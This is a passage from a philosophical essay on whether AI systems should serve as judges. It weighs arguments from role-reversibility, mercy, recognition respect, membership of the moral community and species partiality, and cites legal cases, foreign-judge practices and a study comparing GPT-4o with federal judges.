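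The phrase "robot defendants" needs a careful reading, though. Companies already stand trial, and nobody concludes that a company could sit as a judge. A court can fine a company but can't send it to prison, so a company could never change places with a burglar who faces five years. The same is true of the AI agents that Leibo and colleagues imagine, whose money a court could seize. Taken strictly, role-reversibility would let such an agent decide disputes about money but not sentence anyone to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't propose this, but it seems to follow from what they say, and it would mean different rules for different courts.

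In later work, they call the reason *deontic*, meaning that it doesn't depend on results, and they intend it to hold even if machines become plainly better by every measure. In the earlier formula, such a reason makes *w* greater than zero but doesn't determine its size. People who want humans to decide "always and in principle" can't adopt the whole argument, because it would let robots judge once they could themselves be tried under the law.

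### Could a machine court serve the same ends?

Suppose an army requires its parachute packers to jump occasionally with a parachute they packed. The rule is sensible because it makes them careful. If a machine later packs parachutes better than any of these packers, it would be silly to reject the machine because it can't jump.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes an objection of this form in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023). He describes role-reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Human judges may have to satisfy this ideal for a democracy to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them without it. He still opposes AI judges because he thinks that they, like his Martian, would decide without legal reasons.

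How far the objection succeeds depends on what the ends are. The case for role-reversibility suggests at least three candidates: seriousness, equality and self-rule.

Of the benefits claimed for shared vulnerability, seriousness is the easiest to secure by other means. Judges who are themselves subject to the law are supposed to take the process seriously and respect the gravity of their decisions. But a program doesn't get bored or rush to finish, and its operators can check whether it examines the thousandth case as thoroughly as the first.

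Equality is harder to assess. The king's exemption is offensive because it ranks him above everyone else. A sentencing program with no interests has no rank, and it would also sentence the legislators who adopted it and the engineers who built it if they broke the law. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make a society freer and more equal by reducing some people's domination of others. They may be right about an official who bullies applicants. But a minister who could quietly adjust the program would be in much the same position as the king.

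The equality objection also gets stronger as machines become more like us. If a court appointed an artificial person who was immune from all laws, defendants would face a judge who really was above them.

Self-rule would be the hardest goal for a machine court to serve. Citizens can vote for a machine judge, as drivers can vote for speed cameras that will also catch them. But a speed camera enforces a limit that the legislature chose. If the law allows a prison sentence of three to five years and the machine picks five, no citizen has chosen that sentence.

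A critic can reply that citizens already have little part in judging. An American federal judge holds office for life, and the public influences her appointment about as indirectly as it would influence the purchase of a computer system. But the judge, unlike the computer, is one of the people the law governs. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this has value in itself, even if it never improves a verdict, and the parachute example can't refute them because nobody values parachute packing for its own sake. Still, their argument gives a sceptic no compelling reason to agree. The appeal to self-rule is more convincing for juries, where ordinary citizens do the judging.

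### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), was published the same day as the objection. It connects role-reversibility with mercy, tracing the connection through the philosophy of criminal justice from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca. They claim that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

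Mercy means punishing someone less than he deserves, which is different from deciding a hard case correctly. If a rule against vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance, a good judge makes an exception because the rule was never meant for ambulances, and a capable machine might learn to do the same. According to UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez argued in a February lecture that legal rules can't fully explain mercy, and that this makes it "far harder to automate". That is a weaker claim than saying mercy can't be automated, although the law school's summary may not capture his exact view.

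The weaker claim is more credible. People can't state the rules they use to recognize a friend's face, yet machines have learned to recognize faces from examples. Similarly, a system trained on thousands of past pardons would probably learn to recommend lighter sentences in similar cases. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that this is only leniency, because mercy has to come from someone who was free to insist on the full punishment. Perhaps so, but a prisoner released a year early may not care about the difference.

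Mercy is also less closely tied to vulnerability than it first appears. Kings, the example of a judge outside the law, have traditionally held the power to pardon, and believers pray for God's mercy without imagining that God could be the next defendant. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say only that role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy. That claim is compatible with both examples, but it means a judge could be merciful without role-reversibility.

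An experiment gives some idea of how human judges and an AI respond to a defendant who invites sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The question was whether to uphold the conviction of a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. Depending on the version, he was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The versions also differed in whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction or overturning it. The table gives approximate results for the versions where the ruling favoured upholding it.

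| Who decided | Upheld the sympathetic general's conviction | Upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the earlier ruling whoever the defendant was, while the judges usually overturned the sympathetic general's conviction. Only 31 judges were spread over the four versions of the case, so the exact percentages mean little. Strangely, the judges upheld the sympathetic general's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured overturning it. GPT-4o is also an old model now, though Posner and Saran report that many other models largely behaved the same way.

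These results are weak support for preferring human judges for their mercy. The appeal concerned whether the general was guilty in law, and his later regret had little or no bearing on that. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They were also unlikely to face an international tribunal for arming a foreign militia, so a realistic fear of changing places can't explain their leniency. The students could commit crimes and go to prison just as the judges could, yet they behaved like the machine. If the judges' leniency was mercy, they gave it to a repentant Croat and withheld it from a defiant Serb, and it would be hard to show the Serb that this was better than no mercy at all.

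Posner doesn't conclude from the experiment that AI will soon replace human judges. In an April lecture described in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that was unlikely.

American courts also do much to discourage juries from showing mercy. A Cato Institute article criticizes lawyers and judges for quickly removing potential jurors who express sympathy for acquitting on grounds of conscience. Judges also tell those who remain to decide only the facts and not to consider the punishment, so jurors may convict assuming the sentence will be light. It is odd to instruct jurors this way if verdicts are reserved for humans because they can show mercy.

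A narrower rule would serve mercy better. The machine could decide guilt and set the sentence, and a human could reduce it but never increase it. No human error could then put an innocent person in prison or keep anyone there longer. The rule would create some unfairness between prisoners, since likeable ones would probably be treated more leniently, and some risk to the public from people released early.

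### Judges who will never be in the dock

The three questions adapted from the Routleys apply here. The first is whether all the humans whom the rule admits share the vulnerability. In England only a mother can commit infanticide, a separate offence from murder, but male judges may try women for it. American immigration judges are citizens, so the government can't deport them as it can deport the people who appear before them. A judge with a house and a pension is unlikely to face a charge of sleeping in a park.

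Whether these judges could change places with the defendant depends on what "could" means. If it means a realistic chance, many judges could not. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, separates *inherent* vulnerability, such as the fact that everyone can fall ill and die, from *situational* vulnerability, which comes from circumstances such as poverty or discrimination. Judges share the inherent kind with every defendant but often have much less of the situational kind, so a court that required a realistic chance of changing places would have to recruit judges from the neighbourhoods where the police make most arrests.

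If "could" means only that the punishment would hurt the judge too, every human passes, including the king, who would suffer in prison but can't be sent there. If it means only that the law applies to the judge, parliament could make a computer qualify by passing a law that sends software convicted of burglary to prison.

The principle therefore requires both that the law apply to the judge and that its penalties be ones she would actually suffer. Most judges and jurors in ordinary criminal trials meet this standard. The immigration judge doesn't, so this argument doesn't support reserving deportation orders for her.

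The male judge in the infanticide trial is a borderline case. Someone could say he qualifies because he could at least face trial for killing a child. If we describe the roles more broadly, more judges qualify, but eventually machines do too. If it is enough that other people can judge the judge and act on the result, AI systems already qualify, because their developers test them and retrain the ones that do badly. Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns against pretending that we hold humans to higher standards than we really do and then faulting AI for falling short. A defender of human judges can avoid this mistake by applying the same description of the roles to humans and AI.

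### Putting a machine at risk

All the machines that the rule excludes lack the feature today, since no court can put an AI on trial and punish it. A legislature could try to change this by making any AI judge that broke the law liable to shutdown or retraining.

Shutdown would matter only if the AI had something to lose. Pasquale argues that a robot can't truly be punished, because it doesn't feel regret or dismay at losing its liberty or assets. Its makers could program it to look remorseful on the way to jail, but this would only simulate the emotion. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that AI lacks vulnerability, irreplaceability and personal projects. A prisoner loses years for which he had plans. If a court shuts down an AI that has no plans, and an identical copy starts work the next morning,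 it is hard to say what the court has taken from anyone.

Suppose engineers build an AI judge with projects of its own and no backup copy. Shutting it down for good might be more like execution than imprisonment. Retraining could change what it cares about, which no lawful prison sentence is supposed to do to a human. If it were suspended for five years, it might wake up to find its projects ruined, but it wouldn't have experienced those years as a prisoner does. The AI would be vulnerable, perhaps more so than any human, but not to the punishment it gave people.

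It also matters who can inflict the loss. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* describes how someone who confides in an AI companion makes herself vulnerable, while the company that controls it is outside the conversation and doesn't answer to her within it. An AI judge would have a similar company behind it, and if that company could shut the judge down or retrain it at will, the judge would be vulnerable to its maker rather than to the law. We would think a human judge less fit for office if her employer could rewrite her values overnight. This kind of vulnerability is a reason not to make the AI a judge, so role-reversibility would require a penalty that only a court could impose, under the same law that the AI applied to others.

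Even if all this were possible, doing it might be wrong. Sparrow's objection to weapons that could suffer punishment applies here. People would be creating a being that could suffer in prison, mainly so that it could decently send others there. They would also be giving it a motive to please whoever could punish it.

So the answer to the second question is favourable, but only for now. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this when they allow for robot defendants. A law based on their argument should exclude AI judges on the ground that the courts can't try and punish them, and should say what would have to change before they could be allowed.

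### Knowing what prison is like

People may want a judge to be vulnerable so that she understands what she is doing, or because they think it unfair for anyone to impose a punishment they could never suffer themselves. Pasquale emphasizes understanding. He writes that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of a prison stay, or the need caused by losing benefits.

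Most judges have never been prisoners. The people who know prison best have served time there, and US federal law keeps anyone with a felony conviction off juries unless their civil rights have been restored. An AI that was at no risk of going to prison, but had studied thousands of prisoners' letters and medical records, might predict what five years inside would do to a particular man better than a judge who had only toured the building.

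Pasquale might answer that such an AI has information but doesn't really grasp what it describes. If the worry is that its sentences will be too harsh, people can check them. Understanding in this sense is a reliability ground, and it no longer applies once the AI's sentences take proper account of what prison does to people. A defendant who wants another human to feel the weight of his sentence, even though this won't change it, is asking for something closer to recognition respect, the respect owed to someone simply as a person.

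Fairness doesn't depend on understanding. Suppose legislators who have all fought in a war, and know exactly what it is like, vote for conscription but exempt their own children. Other parents have a complaint against them, however well the legislators understand war and even if the war is necessary. An AI judge that understood prison perfectly would still be imposing a penalty it could never suffer, so no improvement in its performance would remove this objection. Unlike the legislators, though, the AI hasn't exempted itself or its family from anything. To apply the complaint to the AI, a defender of reserving the decision for humans has to rely on the disputed claim that citizens should do their own judging.

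Keeping human judges still means worse decisions, with 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases in the earlier bail example. The thought "there but for the grace of god" also applies to the people who suffer those mistakes. If any of us could be the defendant, a human judge could wrongly jail any of us, and that is a reason to want the more accurate court.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a community may accept some extra risk to go on judging itself. That reply is fair when everyone runs about the same risk, but less so when the errors fall mostly on people in a few poor neighbourhoods and most of the voters who prefer human judges will never need bail.

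## Testing the reply from membership of the moral community

A community that accepts extra risk so that it can go on judging itself needs a way to decide who belongs to it. One possible test is liability to the same punishments. Another is membership of the *moral community*, which consists of those who owe one another justification and can hold one another to account. If a judge should pass this second test, an AI could be an outsider even if it judged better than any human and the courts could punish it.

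### Blaming people and managing them

In the 1960s the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it much less. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *participant* attitudes, because they belong to relationships in which people expect some goodwill from each other. He contrasted them with the *objective* attitude, which treats a person as someone to manage, cure or train. We take that attitude towards a man whose delusions have cut him off from reality. We can also take it towards anyone for a while, perhaps to get a rest from a difficult colleague.

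A court can blame a burglar, which assumes that he can answer for what he did, or it can handle him as a risk to the neighbourhood. Some people who oppose AI judges fear that a machine could only handle him as a risk.

Darwall (2007) explains what blame adds in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*. If someone is standing on your foot, you might let him see that you are in pain, which gives him the same reason to end the pain that anyone nearby would have. Or you might demand that he get off, which gives him what Darwall calls a *second-personal* reason, one that depends on your authority to make the demand. If he ignores the demand, you have grounds for complaint. Darwall thinks moral obligations are what members of the moral community have the authority to demand of each other, and that courts punish people in that community's name.

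To belong to the moral community, one must be able to recognize a legitimate demand and hold oneself to it. Even a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups assumes that he has this ability, since otherwise she would only be threatening him. The ability doesn't depend on species. An intelligent alien who could make and answer claims would qualify, while a newborn baby wouldn't yet, though it would still be a moral patient.

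Darwall's account suggests why someone might object to an AI judge no matter how good its results are. He says that good results alone are the wrong kind of reason for holding a person responsible. A man with a gift for reforming burglars would have no right to lock one in his cellar, even if it worked. Similarly, accuracy alone wouldn't give an AI the authority to sentence anyone.

But skill doesn't give human judges that authority either. They get it from the community through the law and lose it when they retire, and it isn't obvious why a community couldn't authorize a machine in the same way. Darwall's test for any authority is whether the people subject to it could reasonably be expected to accept it. A defendant might well accept the more accurate court, or even demand it. Darwall allows consequences to matter as part of a second-personal reason, and "you owed me your best effort not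 to jail me by mistake" is a complaint of that kind. His account therefore requires a court's sentence to express the community's demand, but leaves open whether a member of the community has to choose the sentence.

### Bearing the weight of a correct decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that humans should make at least some of the decisions that change people's lives, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Even if an AI reached the same conclusions as human experts, she argues, its decisions would not give the defendant and the patient the *recognition respect* they deserve. Unlike admiration, this kind of respect does not have to be earned.

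Susienka thinks that in serious cases this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must endorse the judgment for this particular defendant, knowing what it will do to his life, and the decision should affect her emotionally. An official who reads out an AI's conclusion without endorsing it herself has not borne that weight, even if the conclusion is correct.

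Her concern differs from the responsibility gap because it arises even when nothing has gone wrong, and somebody already has a duty. Because of their roles, a judge owes defendants justice and respect, and a doctor owes patients care. If they hand over the decision, they leave part of that duty undone. An AI court that treated everyone alike wouldn't fix this, since every defendant would lack a judge who recognized him as an equal.

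Susienka denies that an AI could bear the weight of a decision. She says it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. She also objects that it judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. This last claim is too strong. A patient who learns that 2 in 100 people like her die in an operation has learned something important about her own prospects.

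Susienka also makes a claim that depends more directly on membership. Even if an AI became able to bear the weight, she says, people would have to ask whether to hand their responsibility to an agent without "the relational obligations that we bear to one another". She raises this only briefly, but a family example shows its appeal. Even if a kind stranger sat with your dying mother and was deeply moved, it would still have been your place to be there.

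A judge has usually never met the defendant. She owes him a fair sentence because the state appointed her, rather than because of a personal relationship. If the office creates this duty, an AI appointed as a judge might owe it too, provided the AI is capable of having duties.

The other half of Susienka's argument concerns the people who hand decisions over. She follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs citizens who feel "effective responsibility" for their society and have faith in each other's abilities. People who must apply a law to someone in front of them have reason to keep asking whether the law is right. Some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, and juries have acquitted people in defiance of the law. Susienka fears that if machines applied the law, citizens might stop asking whether it is right and lose the ability to answer. She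 thinks this would diminish their own dignity.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), give some reason to be careful with the word "dignity". They separate the dignity that every human has, which others can fail to honour but can't reduce, from the social dignity of an office. AI can reduce only the social kind. Protecting judges' status would be a poor reason to keep anyone in jail by mistake. Dewey's concern is more serious because it is about citizens' abilities. But it is a prediction that evidence could contradict, and if it is right, letting humans decide a fair share of cases might be enough to preserve those abilities.

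A more basic difficulty is that someone can bear the weight of a decision she didn't choose. Where the law fixes a minimum sentence, a judge may have to impose ten years when she would have chosen four. She can still study the case, face the defendant and feel the burden. She could presumably do the same with a machine's sentence if she understood the grounds for it and agreed that courts should use the machine. Susienka fears that reviewers would merely sign and take the blame, but that is a doubt about how institutions would behave, and experience could remove it.

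Recognition respect can also be a reason not to leave a decision to a human. A doctor who refuses to use a better scan because she wants the diagnosis to be her own isn't taking her patient seriously. If an AI only matches the experts, as in Susienka's main case, even a modest loss of recognition may be enough reason to leave the decision with humans. But if the AI does better, that loss has to be weighed against the harm from the extra mistakes humans would make.

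Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She would also let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because they had suffered from biased courts. In the earlier formula, her *w* is above zero but finite, and she would let the public decide where to draw the line.

### A people that judges itself

The appeal to Dewey suggests a political version of the argument. On this view, a people governs itself only if its members make the decisions that bind them, and an AI isn't a member. Many countries already reserve offices for citizens on similar grounds.

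In *Cabell v. Chavez-Salido* (1982), three immigrants living lawfully in Los Angeles County had applied to become deputy probation officers. California required citizenship, and both sides agreed that this was why two of them weren't hired. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the requirement by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that self-government begins with defining the community, and that a state may let only citizens exercise its power to coerce people. California didn't have to show that the immigrants would be worse at the job, so the law allowed a preference for citizens that didn't depend on performance.

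Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court showed how narrow this permission was. In *Bernal v. Fainter* (1984), it struck down a Texas rule that only citizens could be notaries, the officials who authenticate documents and administer oaths. The challenger was a Mexican-born paralegal who had lived in the United States since 1961. The court distinguished a notary's largely clerical duties from posts that involve making policy or exercising routine authority over individuals with broad discretion. Texas also argued that notaries needed to know state law, but it didn't test anyone's knowledge of it.

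A similar principle for machines would reserve sentencing, where judges have wide discretion, but not the calculation of a fine from a table. It would also stop lawmakers from using membership instead of testing competence.

But the citizenship comparison has a weakness, because many self-governing countries let foreigners serve as judges. *Foreign Judges on Constitutional Courts* (Dziedzic, 2018) reports that over 100 countries expressly require judges to be citizens, but that in over 30 countries foreigners sit on the highest courts and decide constitutional cases. *An Introduction to Foreign Judges on Domestic Courts* (Dziedzic and Young, 2023) counts more than 50 jurisdictions with foreign judges across domestic courts generally.

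Some of these places appoint foreign judges because they have too few qualified lawyers, and others because they want expertise or prestige. Bosnia and Herzegovina puts foreigners on its constitutional court to counterbalance the country's divisions, so they qualify partly because they are outsiders. As Dziedzic points out, foreign judges are not members of "the people" and don't have to live under the laws they help to shape. HKU Law (2022), describing Dziedzic's book on the Pacific, reports that people there have come to see foreign judges as representatives of a transnational profession.

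Countries often treat foreign judges differently from citizen judges, though. Fiji's 2013 constitution guarantees citizen judges tenure until retirement but limits foreign judges to three-year terms. After independence in 2002, Timor-Leste brought in judges from abroad, mostly from Portuguese-speaking countries. Its parliament dismissed them in 2014, by which time the country's own capacity had improved, according to the US Federal Judicial Center. This looks like a moderate *w*, with people preferring a judge from their own country but accepting an outsider when they need one badly enough.

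If self-government requires every judge to be one of the people, Bosnia gives some of it up whenever its foreign judges rule. A people could choose a machine as a judge and still govern itself if self-government only requires choosing judges it trusts and keeping the power to replace them. A defender of reserving decisions for humans can answer that the defendant can blame a foreign judge, and that the judge can feel ashamed of a bad ruling. Today's machines do differ in this way, but the difference concerns membership of the moral community, so the argument no longer depends on self-government.

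Citizens may also be able to govern themselves without deciding each case. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, accepts that taking humans out of judging could weaken the courts' democratic legitimacy, but thinks public attention might then move from extraordinary trials to the laws themselves.

Winter cites a study of bail in New York City, based on records of 758,027 defendants. In the researchers' simulations, an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, or cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Voters could debate which they wanted. At present, the balance between jailing and crime results from thousands of separate rulings, without a vote.

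Winter's larger worry is about judicial independence. Legislators might cite a machine court's lack of public legitimacy to justify giving it less and less discretion, until it could no longer check the government. This is a strong objection to some machine courts, but it concerns who ends up with power, and it would also apply to a human court that the government controlled.

### Infants, strangers and newcomers

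On the first question, nearly all the human judges a rule admits can make and answer claims, so they belong to the moral community in Darwall's sense. Infants belong in a looser sense, because people owe them care and bring them up to take part, but nobody would let them serve as judges. Membership therefore isn't enough to qualify a judge. A judge must also be competent, and the AI is supposed to be more competent than the humans.

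Citizenship fits less well. A foreign judge can judge fairly without it. And when a French court tries a Canadian tourist for theft, the tourist isn't taking part in her own people's self-government, but few would call the trial illegitimate for that reason. She and the judge need to share, at most, the ability to hold each other to account.

It is harder to say whether all the excluded machines lack that ability. Susienka grants that many AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings but denies that they can take moral responsibility. To join the practice, an AI would need to tell a fair complaint from an unfair one rather than apologize for both, change its conduct because the complaint was fair, and make claims of its own that others had to answer.

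If a machine's makers had trained it to apologize, its apology would prove as little as trained statements about its feelings. But Darwall's account does not rule out a future machine qualifying as a member of the moral community.

Membership of the moral community is a better reason for having a human answer to the defendant than for having a human choose his sentence. If the machine could supply its real reasons, a judge might examine them, adopt the machine's sentence and explain it to the defendant. The defendant would then get much of the recognition that Susienka wants for him, without the extra mistakes that come from having a human choose the sentence.

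### Who controls admission

A critic will point out that humans wrote the test for membership, decide who passes it, and keep the offices if nobody else passes. "Member" could then be a polite word for "human". American law, for example, restricted naturalization by race until 1952, and immigrants from Japan could not become citizens. A rule that reserved a job for citizens therefore excluded those immigrants because of their race, even though it didn't mention race.

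The way people recognize each other gives the suspicion some support. According to *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, we usually identify a creature as a person beforehand, typically "on biological lines", rather than inferring this from its abilities, and that identification allows us to interpret it as a person. If so, people might see an AI as only a clever imitation even if it did everything that members of the moral community do.

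Susienka's further claim is especially open to this objection. If an AI has no obligations to humans because nobody has treated it as a member of the moral community, and nobody will treat it as one because it has no such obligations, it can never become a member.

A defender can fairly say that existing members always have some control over admission. Adults decide when children are old enough to serve on a jury, and citizens set the terms for immigrants. The better reply is that humans don't control membership of the moral community itself. On Darwall's account, anyone with the necessary ability already has standing, whether or not others acknowledge it. Slaveholders didn't remove enslaved people from the moral community by refusing to hear their complaints.

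The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains that the moral community's demands rest on principles acceptable to each member as a free and rational agent. An AI with the right abilities would be such an agent, so humans who excluded it would be making a mistake by their own standard. If membership depended on species instead, excluding a chimpanzee couldn't be a mistake of this kind, because no discovery about its abilities would show that it was human.

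The reply shows that membership and species are different ideas, but people could still apply the membership test as if it were a test of species. Defenders would be more credible if they accepted terms of admission such as these:

1. The terms describe what a candidate must be able to do, without mentioning its biology or what it is made of.
2. Human judges would meet the same standard. Otherwise the rule repeats Texas's mistake of excluding foreigners for an ignorance that it never tested in citizens.
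3. A candidate can start with smaller roles, such as mediating between people who agree to it. This gives it a chance to form the relationships whose absence now counts against it.
4. Duties bring claims with them. People who expect an AI to answer for its conduct must also be willing to hear its complaints, or they are only managing it.
5. The body that decides gives reasons and allows appeals, and neither the judges whose jobs are at stake nor the company that built the AI controls it.

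In *Cabell* the Supreme Court said that foreigners are outside the political community "by definition", but the law also gave many of them a way to become citizens. An earlier decision cited in *Cabell* had allowed New York to turn away foreign teachers who were eligible for citizenship and hadn't applied for it. AI systems have no comparable way to become members. This would matter a great deal if an AI system could meet reasonable terms for membership, though it may not matter much while none can.

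Admission to the moral community needn't be quick or automatic. Immigrants become citizens one at a time, but a company could copy a successful AI a million times overnight, so humans would have good reason to set separate terms for copies. They could also admit an AI and still debate which offices it should hold, as they do with each other.

Someone who would still exclude an AI that met every fair condition cannot appeal to membership in this sense. They would need to defend favouring humans for being human, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did by appealing to loyalty to humanity.

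## Testing the defence that favours humans as humans

Most defenders of human judges point to something that humans can do or suffer and machines can't. Williams (2008) instead holds, in *The Human Prejudice*, that people may favour human beings simply because they are human, and that this isn't a prejudice like racism. His view is a form of *species partiality*, which treats favouring one's own kind as legitimate, like loyalty to family. It comes close to the unqualified speciesism that Fjellstrom doubted any philosopher held.

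Williams thinks humans matter more *to us*, which he finds unsurprising because we are the ones doing the valuing. Critics often assume that anyone who favours humans must also think humans are more important in themselves, but Williams thinks this makes no sense without some religious belief to support it. Christians could believe that humans mattered to the cosmos because God had taken human form. Without a belief of that kind, there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could rank high or low. People who feel insignificant because the universe is so large are also confused, since they assume there is a cosmic standard that they fail to meet.

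Williams argues that preferring humans works differently from racism, even though a racist could also say that white people matter more to white people. When racists and sexists had to justify keeping people out of jobs, "he's black" or "she's a woman" wasn't enough, so they added false claims about intelligence or character. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking for a further reason. A further reason wouldn't help much anyway. Someone who says that humans deserve special treatment because they have language and culture must explain why these matter more than the astonishing things insects do, and the answer is that they matter more to us.

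The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident, since a racist could treat "he's white" as a reason that needs no support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on the grounds that he was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, not how they must work. Williams also admits that the difference doesn't prove his case, because people's inability to give any further reason for favouring humans might only show how deep the prejudice goes.

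Even if Williams is right about the burning building, his point doesn't carry over easily to courts. A fire crew needs no reason to act beyond hearing that there are people inside, but saying that a judge must be human seldom settles an argument, and people who say it usually go on to talk about accountability, vulnerability or respect. Those may be good reasons, but if people feel they need to give them, that suggests being human isn't an obvious qualification for an office. The defendant is human too, and if that is reason enough to rescue him from a fire, it is also a reason to spare him a mistaken prison sentence.

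Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint from which philosophers such as Singer criticize partiality. These philosophers sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. Williams says that taking on this suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide them would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu, whom Grau quotes, reply that the observer would also take in happiness, which might outweigh the suffering. Grau doubts that pleasure elsewhere would console any sane person who felt all that pain.

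A critic of human judges doesn't have to take a side in this dispute. The critic can count 40 mistaken bail rulings without feeling the world's suffering, and the people who suffer from those mistakes matter from an ordinary human point of view.

### Aliens who would run things better

Williams notes that animals can't argue with us, so the only moral question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. There would be other questions if intelligent aliens arrived who could argue with us. The same may already be true of AI, because a chatbot can produce arguments about how people should treat it, although it is disputed whether the chatbot has a mind.

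The aliens in Williams's main example are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much "species-self-assertion" or cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators, who accept, and resisters, who organize under slogans such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against a more powerful one. He thinks they are appealing to species loyalty, an ethical idea that people already use all the time. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature we know of could appeal to its own species in the same way.

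Williams then supposes that these fair-minded, far-sighted aliens conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Collaborators who want to judge everything by principles that humans and aliens share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

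Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He compares Williams's loyalty to that of people who back their tribe, country or race whether it is right or wrong. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but says that if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept it.

Savulescu answers less directly. His main subject is what people would owe to radically enhanced humans and the beings that might come after us. On his view, moral status comes in degrees and depends on the qualities that make someone a person, so smarter people have more of a right to live. He says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. But he would let people resist the aliens out of self-interest, as a soldier might have good reason to desert even if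 duty required him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone with Savulescu's principles could think resistance *morally* right.

Singer's comparison is most convincing when loyalty leads people to harm outsiders. Williams acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany appeals to group identity. But resisters who only want the aliens to leave them alone aren't harming anyone, and it would be odd to call them bigots for not wanting humanity removed. Similarly, a person can reject "my country, right or wrong" and still defend the country against an invasion.

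An AI court poses a different problem from the aliens, who arrive uninvited, want to change what people are like, and presumably can't be made to leave. Suppose instead that a country invited some of the aliens to decide bail cases under its own laws, on three-year contracts like those of Fiji's foreign judges, and could dismiss them at any time. People would have much less reason to resist, because more accurate bail rulings needn't threaten anyone's way of life. If the country might come to depend on them until it had no human judges left, that would be a reason to keep training human judges.

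Loyalty that is admirable elsewhere is also out of place in some roles. A mother may spend her savings on her own child even when a stranger's child needs the money more, but if she is a judge, she may not hear her child's case. We expect officials to put family loyalty aside because other people depend on how they use their power. This is awkward for anyone who models loyalty to humans on loyalty to family. Loyalty to a country is a better model, since many countries reserve offices for citizens, but the usual justification is self-government, which doesn't depend on species.

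### Being human as one reason among several

Grau defends a more moderate view than the word "speciesism" suggests. He finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling and has no wish to excuse cruelty to animals. He claims only that "human being" is one of several categories that can matter morally. It needn't always matter, and in some circumstances an animal could have a moral status equal to a human's or higher. Grau doesn't try to specify when being human matters or how much. Even if his view extends from moral status to public office, it supports at most a *w* above zero and doesn't establish whether *w* is large enough to justify even one extra mistake.

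Savulescu thinks species can't matter even that much, because it is only a fact about chromosomes or about who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the human population is silicon-based instead of carbon-based. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that people had the idea of a human being long before biologists defined the species. In this everyday sense, he says, the silicon-based half would be human too.

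Grau's reply is plausible, but it may not justify permanently barring machines from serving as judges. If people could discover that their neighbours were silicon-based and still think of them as human, the everyday idea of a human can't depend on what someone is made of. A machine that had grown up in a family, gone to school and made friends might then count as human one day. The everyday idea still excludes today's sentencing software, such as a formula that adds up age and past convictions.

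*Understanding Speciesism* defends a principle that sounds stronger than Grau's: being human is *enough* to make someone a full member of the moral community. But it denies that being human is *necessary*, pointing out that people everywhere have imagined nonhuman persons, such as elves or the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina, and would recognize some of them as moral equals. It also denies that the principle is selfish, since the principle requires healthy adults to make large sacrifices for people whose minds are undeveloped or failing.

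The principle protects a man with severe dementia whatever abilities he has lost. Reserving a decision for humans, however, means using the word "human" to exclude candidates. That requires the further claim that only humans qualify, which someone can reject while believing firmly in human equality.

Shelly Kagan offers an alternative that does not rely on species. He suggests that most people who seem to be speciesists really care about whether someone is, or could have been, a *person*, meaning roughly a rational and self-aware being. A child born with severe brain damage may never become a person in this sense but could have been one, whereas a mouse could not. This would explain why people give the child a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, and why they would give an intelligent alien full status.

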